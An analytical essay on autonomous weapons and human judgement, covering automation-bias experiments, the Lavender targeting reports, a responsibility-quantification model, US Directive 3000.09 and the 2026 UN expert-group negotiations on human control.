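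Schwarz and Renic ask whether programming a system in advance, without knowing exactly what it will do, is the same as deciding in the moment to kill. Heller accepts that nobody can know every target beforehand, but points out that soldiers have long fought without this knowledge. In reconnaissance by fire, for instance, they shoot at places where an enemy may be hiding. Schwarz and Renic reply that such a soldier still understands what it means to kill a person, and can take responsibility for it. This is true, but it is also true of a commander who orders the use of an autonomous weapon. If she differs from the soldier in an important way, it is probably in how much can change between the order and the strike, and in how much she knows about what the munitions will find.

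Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, adds that applying the law often takes little judgement, because its categories mostly depend on what people can see. A soldier surrenders by raising his hands or waving a white flag, and telling a pickup truck from a tank is the same task for a person as for a machine. This argument is persuasive in clear cases. Similarly, a man who leaves his house to whichever of his children lives in the village when he dies has already settled who gets it, even if he does not know which child that will be. But if his daughter spends only weekends there, the executor has to decide whether she "lives" in the village.

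The commander's order is like the will. "Attack tanks" needs no interpretation when a tank is in an open field with its gun pointing at her troops. When the object is a harvester seen through dust, the software applies a threshold for how closely it must match a tank, which an engineer may have set without thinking of harvesters. Heller accepts that some cases require human judgement, such as one involving two boys with toy guns. He also thinks the law permits an attack on a tank carrying wounded soldiers if the harm is proportionate, which somebody has to judge.

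### A mine, a torpedo and a learning weapon

People also leave some things undecided when they activate older weapons. Phillips writes that in 1943 Germany introduced the Falke, a torpedo that homed in on sound to correct for errors of aim. She notes that if "selecting" a target includes merely detecting it, most modern weapons are autonomous. Lundgren and Wood, unlike Taddeo and Blanchard, think that even a landmine meets the standard definition of an autonomous weapon. Whether or not these weapons count as autonomous, they differ in what people decide in advance.

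| Weapon | What people settle beforehand | What they leave open | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | The place, and the pressure that sets it off | Who dies, and when | Who steps on it |
| Homing torpedo | The ship to aim at, and when to fire | The last part of the course, and sometimes which ship it hits | The sounds it picks up |
| Munition with fixed software | The class of target, the area and the time | Which objects it hits | How well each object matches the description |
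| Munition that keeps learning after launch | A starting description, the area and the time | Which objects it hits, and what counts as a target | What it has learned since launch |

Nobody thinks that a landmine decides anything, but many states have banned anti-personnel mines. A soldier who lays one settles less about whom it will hit, and when, than a commander who fires a homing torpedo, since the mine may kill anyone who treads on it, possibly years later. The user of a more sophisticated device can therefore settle much more in advance, even though people are more tempted to say that such a device decides. The commander leaves very little unsettled about what the torpedo will hit if only one ship is within range of its sensors, but more if it is fired into a convoy.

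Heller cites two American weapons as precedents, the Mark 46 homing torpedo and CAPTOR, a naval mine that releases a Mark 46 when it detects a submarine. Schwarz and Renic object that the systems critics worry about most will use AI to identify targets by much broader criteria. This is a good objection whether or not the AI decides anything. A criterion like "people who behave like fighters" could cover a great many people an attacker would want to spare, far more than the few such targets covered by "submarines in this strait".

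A munition that keeps learning after launch is the hardest case for Robillard. Under the Dutch definition of 2017, an autonomous weapon attacks only targets that match "predefined criteria". But France suggested in 2016 that a future weapon might select a target independently of the criteria set during programming. The commander could not then be sure that the munition would keep to the tanks she chose as targets for the whole two hours. Lundgren and Wood argue that such a weapon would almost certainly be unlawful, because nobody could test it adequately before use. A munition that learns in the laboratory and stays fixed afterwards is easier to test, although it may still encounter something in the square that it wasn't trained on, such as a harvester.

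### Choosing a class and choosing an individual

Writers on these weapons sometimes use "the decision" to mean Leveringhaus's macro-choice of a category and sometimes to mean his micro-choice of an individual. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a weapon that is left to decide on a specific target after a human has initially framed the selection. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt calls weapons semi-autonomous if they engage "specific targets or categories of targets" that an operator has selected. The commander selected only a category, so her munitions would be semi-autonomous under Schmitt's definition, taken literally, but are autonomous on the UN expert group's reading.

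An invented example shows how much she leaves open. Suppose her square holds 20 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, and the software flags 90 per cent of the tanks and 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles. On average it will flag 18 tanks and 4 civilian vehicles, so about 18 per cent of the 22 flagged objects will be civilian. If each of the ten munitions hits a different flagged object, they could strike any of 646,646 sets of ten, of which only 43,758 consist entirely of tanks. If every set is equally likely, the chance that the munitions hit no civilian vehicles is about 7 per cent, and on average nearly two of the ten will hit civilian vehicles.

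The commander chose tanks as the class of target, and the system chose the individual targets, though only in the sense that a sieve chooses stones. No human chose the ten targets that the munitions strike. The engineers may never have heard of this square, and the commander did not know where the vehicles would be. Robillard is therefore right that people chose the class, but wrong if he means that they had also picked the individual targets. He could still hold the commander responsible, because if she knew the error rates and roughly how many vehicles were there, she could foresee that some of the targets would probably be civilian.

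The size of the number exaggerates the problem, however. If the software flagged all 20 tanks and nothing else, ten munitions could still strike 184,756 different sets of ten, and the commander might reasonably not care which. The choice she left open matters only if the possible targets differ in ways that someone ought to consider, such as whether a vehicle is a tank or a harvester, or whether its crew is firing or eating lunch.

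A human who chooses an individual as a target may also know very little about him. Bellaby describes American "signature strikes", in which the attackers do not know who a person is and target him because his behaviour fits a pattern they associate with militants. A person can approve such a strike after checking only that the behaviour fits the pattern.

Now suppose the commander chooses a smaller area and a shorter time, so the munitions will encounter only 2 tanks and 5 civilian vehicles. With the same error rates, the software will flag 1.8 tanks and 0.1 civilian vehicles on average, so about one flag in 19 is wrong. If its errors are independent, it will flag both tanks and nothing else in about 73 per cent of such missions. In those missions, the munitions have no choice between targets, and the commander has come close to picking both tanks herself.

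The software is the same in both missions, so it either decides in both or merely executes a process in both. The missions differ in how much the commander left open when she activated the munitions. A smaller area improves accuracy only if it holds fewer civilian vehicles for each tank, so she needs to know what is there. Even then, the software may correctly identify a tank whose crew a human would have spared.

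The dispute over the word "decide" therefore matters much less than it seems to. Anyone who agrees with Robillard that the munitions decide nothing still has to explain why it is acceptable that no human considered the harvester or the crew at lunch, and anyone who disagrees still has reason to prefer the smaller mission. The word does matter for Sparrow's strongest argument from respect, which requires the robot itself to do the killing. It also matters in practice, because Robillard and Bellaby both warn that the excuse "the machine decided" can make people feel less responsible than they are.

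## Does a person who approves a machine's target decide?

Many critics of autonomous weapons would be satisfied if a human approved every strike. Suppose the commander sets her ten loitering munitions to require an operator's approval before they dive. The software draws a box around an object and labels it a tank, and the operator presses "approve" or "reject". An operator who approves whatever the software proposes adds little to the attack except a short delay and a person who can be blamed for it, even though he could reject any strike in the square.

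Two operators might approve the same ten tanks as targets. The first looks at every picture and would have rejected a combine harvester if the software had proposed one, while the second would have approved it. Only the first operator decided that the ten objects were tanks. The operators differ in how they would have responded to a software error, so the difference doesn't show when they approve correct targets. Researchers can detect it by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

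### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this with 135 people at a university laboratory and 423 Americans online. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then played the operator of an armed drone that visited twelve sites. At each site they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again, and finally they fired a missile or withdrew.

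The robot's advice was random. It disagreed half the time, whatever the participant had said.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

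The online participants' final accuracy was below the 50 per cent expected by chance because their first answers were mostly right, so the robot was mostly wrong when it disagreed. Almost nobody changed their answer when the robot agreed, so the loss of accuracy over all twelve sites was about half the loss shown in the table, roughly 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projected one, and online participants reversed 65.1 per cent of disputed answers even when a plain machine gave its advice in a text box. When the machine agreed with people, they became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, though its agreement carried no information. In Prunkl's terms, this is a problem of authenticity as well as agency, because the operator feels surer of her own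 judgement for no good reason.

Still, participants had reason to defer to the robot. They could look at the last photograph for as long as they liked, but it no longer showed the answer, and nobody told them how well they or the robot were doing. The robot said that it could be wrong, but also that it was programmed to process such images. On a five-point scale, the online participants rated its ability at 3.78 and their own at 2.85. People who believe an adviser is better at a task than they are should often take its advice.

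The experiment therefore shows that people can fail to notice that an adviser is useless. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, because participants had little except a fading memory to check the robot's advice against. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so they might have deferred just as much to a confident human. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task bears no resemblance to real military target identification, and call for studies of people with relevant training.

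### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared machine advice with human advice on a task where people could check the advice themselves. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as thoroughly tested and trained or as still in testing, and made its advice right or wrong at random.

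People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. That figure includes the roughly half of rounds in which the advice agreed with them, so it is not directly comparable with the reversal rates for the robot. The human adviser was more persuasive than the AI when both were thoroughly tested, but less persuasive when both were still in testing.

The main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI, measured by how much they knew about it, had heard about it and had used it, were the most likely to change their answer on an AI's advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, the rate was 25 per cent for this group, 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

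If that is right, a short course on AI could make an operator more gullible than no course at all. But the curve includes changes for the better as well as for the worse, so the lower rate at the top does not by itself show better judgement. Few people were near the top, since only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered both questions in a short quiz on AI. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had little reason to stick to their own answers.

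### Trained personnel

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the picture contained enough information to work out the right answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the survey group did so in 9.0 per cent.

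Those percentages understate the problem, because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets also behaved roughly as a sensible operator should. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it hardly mattered to them whether the adviser was human or a machine.

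Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets were also much better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against the public's 52 per cent, and people who get into West Point may be harder to mislead anyway. The cadets were also not serving officers who had spent months with a system that was nearly always right. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with variable ones.

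Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of algorithm aversion, an excessive distrust of machines. But the cadets' figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include rounds in which correct advice confirmed the first answer, so nobody had any reason to switch. The 516 rounds in the cadets' total are about as many as 236 cadets would have had in all their easier rounds with AI advice. Excessive distrust can certainly lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues say that when the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, its crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

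Both aircraft experiments measured errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. An operator who must approve each strike is mainly at risk of errors of commission, but one who only supervises the munitions and can call them off is at risk of errors of omission. If the software does not flag the children near the tank, the supervisor may never look for them. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a veto works.

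The experiments also tested only whether people could recognise an object, not whether they would choose to spare a crew eating lunch. Adriana Salatino and colleagues studied a choice closer to that one in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). Military cadets played drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage, with no AI, an aggressive AI or a cautious one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible with either AI, although an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in the difficult cases.

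Feeling less responsible did not make the cadets less responsible, because they still made the choice. But someone who feels that a machine is partly responsible for a death may try less hard to find reasons to prevent it.

### Lavender

The best-known real case is Lavender, software that the Israeli army has used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to make sure the target was a man, and that he was little more than a stamp of approval. According to the officers, the army knew that the software was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

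The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that an attack complied with the law and the army's own rules. Kahn and colleagues later wrote that the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. Citing Elizabeth Dwoskin's December 2024 investigation in the Washington Post, they attributed the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders had accepted.

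These accounts only partly conflict. An army can require an independent examination, and some of its officers may still skip it when they have hundreds of names to get through. One officer's figure of 20 seconds also would not establish how long most approvals took, so it would be rash to base a general claim about Lavender on it.

What an officer checks matters more than how long the check takes. Suppose the software mistakes a civil servant for a militant because he now has a phone that a militant used to own. An officer who checks only that the target is male will approve the strike whether he spends 20 seconds or 20 minutes on it. On the officers' account, then, a human approved each target, but nobody decided whether the target was a militant.

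If Kahn and colleagues are right, the main human decision came earlier, when commanders set how confident they had to be before treating someone as a target. A lower threshold makes targets of more militants and more people who are not militants. Setting it is a choice of a class of target, like the commander's choice of tanks, and those who made that choice should answer for it. Blaming an officer at the end of the process for approving too quickly could even help those commanders avoid responsibility.

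American forces have reduced the number of people involved in targeting. Kahn and colleagues describe how 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using software called Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly brought senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days to reach them. Faster information could give commanders more time to think about each target, or let them approve more targets in the same time. The speed alone does not show which happened.

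### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of how much a person contributes to what she and a machine do together. It is based on how uncertain the outcome remains to somebody who knows the machine's output. If the output always determines whether a strike happens, the person contributes nothing, and if it gives no information about it, the outcome is entirely up to her.

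They measure uncertainty as entropy, written H. For an event with two possible results, one of which has probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a certain result has an entropy of 0. If Z is the outcome and Y the machine's output, human responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z),

where H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, once Y is known. The result is always between 0 and 1.

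Suppose the software advises a strike for half the objects it examines. The operator follows its advice 95 per cent of the time, whether or not it advises a strike, so half the objects are struck and H(Z) is 1. Once the advice is known, the remaining uncertainty about her decision is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29. Her score is therefore about 0.29. If she followed the advice 99 per cent of the time, it would be about 0.08.

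| Share of advice followed | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 0% (always does the opposite) | 0 |

The fifth row shows that random disobedience raises the score as much as good judgement does, which is a serious flaw. An operator who ignores the screen and tosses a coin scores 1, the highest possible, without exercising any judgement. Two operators who each overrule 5 per cent of the advice get the same score, even if one rejects the harvesters and the other rejects advice at random.

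The opposite error is also possible. If the software and an operator who studies every object are both always right, she will follow its advice every time and score 0, even though she would have made the same decisions without it. Someone who approves everything without looking would get the same score.

Douer and Meyer could reply that they are measuring a causal share, not its quality. They also assume, when they apply the formula to weapons, a rational operator who knows how good the machine is, has information of her own, and would overrule the machine only for a reason. The flaw matters when an investigator calculates the score from a real operator's records, where tiredness and carelessness look the same as independence. In the robot experiments, for example, people's final answers in the laboratory matched the robot's about 79 per cent of the time. If the robot named enemies and civilians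 equally often and people followed it equally in both cases, they would score about 0.75, even though they gave up most of the answers that the robot disputed.

The score also depends on which cases one counts. If one counts only the objects the operator sees, and the software proposes to strike all of them, its advice never varies, and anyone who ever refuses scores 1. Suppose instead that one counts all 220 vehicles in the commander's square, of which the software proposes 22 and the operator approves 17. Her score is then about 0.2, because the software excluded the other 198 vehicles without her.

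Despite these problems, the model supports the view that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee her much influence, even if she has the last word. Douer and Meyer calculated scores for operators who always had the final say. If the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, her score fell below 0.2, because a rational operator with a much better machine will usually do what it recommends. They warn that she may then get the blame for outcomes to which she contributed very little. For the same reason, they found that her score could be the same whether she had to approve a strike or merely had the chance to stop it, although their model leaves out time pressure.

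The exception is an operator who weighs a mistaken strike against a missed target very differently from the machine's designers. Her score rose to between 0.4 and 0.5 even when the machine was three times as good at detection. This fits Leveringhaus's case for human agency. As machines get better at recognising tanks, an operator's own ability to recognise them will matter less, but her greater reluctance to kill could still change what happens.

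### Losing the ability to disagree

An operator who can overrule the software on her first day may be less able to do so after a year. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) examine how AI advice affects professionals' autonomy within their field of skill. This autonomy requires both competence in the field and authenticity, and someone can lose it while still running the rest of her life as she likes.

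Their first concern is that AI systems rarely show when they are failing. A radiologist can see that a patient has breathed during a scan and knows that this spoils the image. An operator may have no comparable way to know that the munition's software has encountered a kind of vehicle it was not trained on, and the software may report high confidence in a completely wrong answer. Buijsman and colleagues argue that this damages the operator's ability to judge when she needs to think harder. She might be able to recognise a harvester if she looked closely, but nothing prompts her to do so.

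Their second concern is loss of skill. They cite research in which financial professionals who came to rely more on AI reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. Auditors who had worked mainly with support software were worse at audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. Doctors became less confident of their own diagnoses. People may also never learn a skill. In one study, students using an AI tool gave better comments on each other's work, but their comments became shorter and more generic once the researchers took the tool away.

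This evidence is suggestive but uneven. Some of it is self-reported, and none of it comes from targeting. A doctor who loses confidence may only have learned how often she used to be wrong. Buijsman and colleagues also accept that losing a skill can be harmless, as when a programmer writes less code unaided but produces better code with an assistant. It might likewise do no harm if an operator forgot how to plot a munition's course by hand. It would be far worse if she forgot how to tell a crew that has given up from one that is repairing a track, because she is supposed to make that judgement when she approves a target.

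They also argue that working with AI can change a professional's values without her noticing. For example, if an operator's screen shows how many targets she has processed each hour, she might gradually come to care about that number. She would still reject some targets, and might feel as independent as ever.

To preserve professional judgement, Buijsman and colleagues recommend warnings about when a system is likely to fail, a careful division of work between people and machines, training that maintains the skills people need, and deliberate interruptions that make them reflect. These are sensible design proposals, but they are not yet proven to work for weapons operators.

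### What an operator needs in order to decide

The evidence best supports giving operators independent information. In the robot experiments, people had no evidence that could show the robot was wrong, and they gave up most of the answers it disputed. In the easier rounds of the aircraft test, participants could check the picture, and even members of the public followed wrong advice less than a fifth of the time. The tasks and participants differed too much for a proper comparison, but the result is what one would expect. An operator who sees only a box labelled "tank" has no basis for disputing the label. She needs the raw video and preferably a second source that does not depend on the same sensor.

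People need time to check a picture before it disappears, but time alone does not seem to be enough. People in the robot experiments could deliberate for as long as they liked. In the aircraft test, people changed their answers three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds gave people less time, used more obscured pictures and always came last, so the test cannot isolate the effect of time. A rule that every approval must take at least two minutes would therefore achieve little if the operator had nothing to examine in that time.

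Training is promising but unproven. An army could test it by randomly assigning operators to different courses and then giving them wrong advice in exercises. It should repeat the test after months of ordinary use, when the operators have got used to a machine that is usually right. The test would also avoid the main flaw in Douer and Meyer's measure, because the examiners would know which advice was wrong and could count how often an operator overruled it for that reason.

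Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive the advice, or giving it only when they ask. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in the robot experiments had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Requiring an operator to write down what she can see that shows the object is a tank may help more, because citing the software would then be an obviously inadequate answer.

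The case for the power to refuse, by contrast, does not depend on experiments. An operator who may not reject a target does not decide whether to attack it, however much time and information she has. But a formal power to refuse is not enough, since all the participants in the studies could reject the advice without punishment and many still followed it. None of the studies tested what happens when refusing has consequences, such as a reprimand or having to justify the refusal to a commander.

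That pressure may matter a great deal in practice. Horowitz and Kahn attribute two Patriot accidents in 2003, which killed three friendly airmen, partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's senior officers are at fault if they write procedures telling people to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. An operator who follows such a procedure may see that the object could be a harvester. If she approves it as a target because rejecting it would get her into trouble, her superiors have made most of the decision.

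## How military rules and treaty talks define human judgement and control

An army's written rules largely determine how much its commanders and operators can decide. The officials who write these rules usually refer to human "judgement" or "control" rather than human autonomy, and governments have argued for years over what those words require of someone like the commander with the ten loitering munitions.

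### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, American officials explained that "appropriate" was flexible because the right level could differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. They also distinguished judgement from manual control, defining it as a broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

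By that standard, the commander exercises judgement when she chooses tanks, draws her square and sets the two hours. The directive doesn't require her operator to approve each strike. But before the munitions reach her, testers must show that they work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat them. The munitions must complete their attacks within the time and area she intended. If they can't, they must break off or prompt the operator for further input. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, with clear procedures for switching the system on and off. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the forces receive them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

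A gun that protects a base or a crewed ship from sudden or massed attacks does not need the senior review if an operator supervises it and it attacks only objects. The directive does not prohibit weapons that attack people, but senior officials must review and approve them.

The directive fits the view that people may delegate lethal tasks if they keep command, and its rules on testing would appeal to people who care mainly about results. It would satisfy someone who thinks a human must be able to spare a particular crew only if "appropriate" were read to require that ability.

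The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress. Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 was harsher in tone about responsible AI, but Sari still used the directive's 2023 text that year, which suggests that the strategy did not replace it.

Companies that supply AI to armed forces can set their own limits, and two of the largest have loosened theirs. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policies but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. Companies can change such terms at any time. A ban on weapons also does not clearly cover software that only proposes targets for a person to approve.

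### From guiding principles to a draft

The UN expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons in 2019. They state that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use these weapons, since accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that states should operate them within a responsible chain of human command. "Human-machine interaction" should ensure that their use complies with the law. This interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, so it could include an engineer's work on the software years before an attack. The principles also state that policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human. They do not specify what anyone must do before or during an attack.

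The group became more specific in 2023. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the group concluded that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and should train operators adequately. From 2024 it worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on.

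The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. A day later, AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that the agreed text was not yet public. The clauses are easiest to follow in the draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Machine-made transcripts of the final week show how delegates then changed many of them.

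### Human judgement and control, or control and human judgement

The December draft stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. In the last week of talks, the chair instead proposed "control and human judgment", in which "human" applies only to judgement.

The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the argument that followed. Israel supported the change because it thought the older phrase strongly suggested that humans must keep control while the weapon operates. It said people might exercise judgement through design, settings, mission planning and the decision to activate. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance may require. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently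 human. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the text was clear that humans exercise the control. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the campaigners asked for "human" to apply to both words.

They seem to have lost. Turkey used the new word order when it described the almost finished text on 4 September, and the chair used it when he presented the report the following week. But the change makes little difference to the commander's munitions, because a human set the timer that ends their mission after two hours, and that control works without anybody watching. The word order would matter more if a government claimed that having one machine check another was enough control.

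Delegates also disagreed about what humans have to control. The ICRC agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, in which a system can be under human control even if nobody intervenes when it strikes. Bangladesh accepted that control might be indirect, but did not want human involvement to become "merely remote or procedural".

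A stricter proposal, apparently Ireland's, would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation. No other proposal in the talks came as close to the working veto that Leveringhaus's argument supports. Singapore objected that the requirement would contradict the notion of autonomy, and that nobody can intervene meaningfully in an air defence system when missiles arrive within seconds. The objection is strong for air defence but weak for munitions that circle for two hours, because an operator with a radio link could recall them during most of that time. A rule could treat the two cases differently, as the American directive partly does.

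### What the commander would have to do

Under its general requirement, the GGE on LAWS draft listed five measures that states "should" take.

The commander's weapons would have to operate under a responsible chain of command, and a human would have to assess the legal obligations, especially those that arise when the weapon identifies and selects targets. The draft also asked for "due regard for ethical considerations", but Human Rights Watch reports that the final text cuts the reference to ethics. The law allows the commander to kill the crew eating lunch beside their tank, so that reference was the only part of the measure that might have made anyone consider them.

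People responsible for using the weapon would also have to be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately. They could do this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements (attacks the weapon may carry out by itself). The commander has set all four limits: tanks, two hours, twenty-five square kilometres, and at most ten strikes, because each munition destroys itself when it hits.

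A general who let 500 munitions attack "vehicles" across a province for a week would also have set four limits: on number, target type, area and duration. The ICRC pointed out to the group that these measures set no maximum area or time. The useful part of the clause is therefore the requirement that the limits make the weapon's effects foreseeable. A two-hour attack on tanks in a desert may meet that requirement, but an equally long attack on the same number of tanks in farmland at harvest time would not.

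A draft in the final week no longer mentioned the number of engagements, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for the reference to be restored. The ICRC denied that limiting the number merely duplicated the limits on time and area. Such a limit adds little for munitions that explode on impact, since each can strike only once. It matters far more for a gun or a reusable armed drone, which could attack dozens of objects within the same area. Human Rights Watch did not list the reference among the things cut from the final report, which is weak evidence that the delegates restored it.

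The draft did not make clear whether an army had to take all the measures. Canada did not regard them as existing obligations or think that all of them had to be taken together, and wanted states to choose according to their circumstances. The ICRC said that every measure is necessary with any autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional. If Canada is right, a commander could set a short time limit and no limit on the area. That might be harmless with a slow munition but reckless with one that can fly 200 kilometres.

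The next measure, the draft's clearest protection for the commander's own choice, would stop the system from significantly changing the mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during the attack. A munition that began with tanks and learned to attack the lorries that refuel them would break this rule, even if the lorries were lawful targets. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Turkey stated for the record that the corresponding paragraph did not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation is harmless, but self-protection could mean attacking the soldiers who fired a missile as well as dodging it. In that case, the commander would have authorised attacks on people as well as tanks, perhaps without thinking of them as targets.

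The clause on intervention does not always require that a person be able to stop the weapon. States should ensure that someone can deactivate it in good time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A munition nobody can recall would therefore comply if it neutralised itself at the end of the two hours, and the commander would not be in breach if the enemy jammed the radio link. The ICRC observed that, even when the user can stop the weapon, the clause does not require her to do so.

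Finally, states should keep the weapons within a defined perimeter and use them only against "military objects", to reduce the danger to civilians.

Under the draft, states were also to test the weapons in realistic simulations, train operators, give them controls they can understand, and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". These measures are sensible, but they set no standard for operators to meet. An army could comply with the last one by adding a slide about automation bias to its training course, without testing whether operators notice wrong advice.

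### What the final report left out

On 3 September, the chair removed a paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the revised draft as a basis for agreement.

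According to Human Rights Watch, the final version also drops references to design and development and no longer requires systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The group names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria gave a similar account, saying that a few delegations had demanded changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

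Removing the word "predictable" does not make unpredictable attacks lawful, because a commander must still be able to limit an attack's effects. But it removes a demand on the engineers, who could give the commander a system whose workings nobody can explain, leaving her to rely on test results. The chair said the report's measures rested on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and likely effects, which would preserve part of the idea behind "predictable".

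Human Rights Watch adds that the text now covers only international humanitarian law. In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair described the standard slightly differently, as "international law applicable in armed conflict". Either way, the text would do little for people whom the police target outside war, because their protection comes from human rights law.

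A post for the Lieber Institute concludes that the report does little more than restate existing humanitarian law. Several governments wanted that. Turkey, which has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, stated that even the paragraphs containing "must" bind each country only as far as its existing obligations do. It also denied that control and human judgement amount to a new legal standard or require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The restatement still has some value, because a government that accepted the report's description of an autonomous weapon can no longer easily say, as it could before September, that nobody has agreed what one is.

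### The Red Cross's proposal

Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended that states adopt new law prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, the law would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which they are used. It would also require effective human supervision with a chance to intervene.

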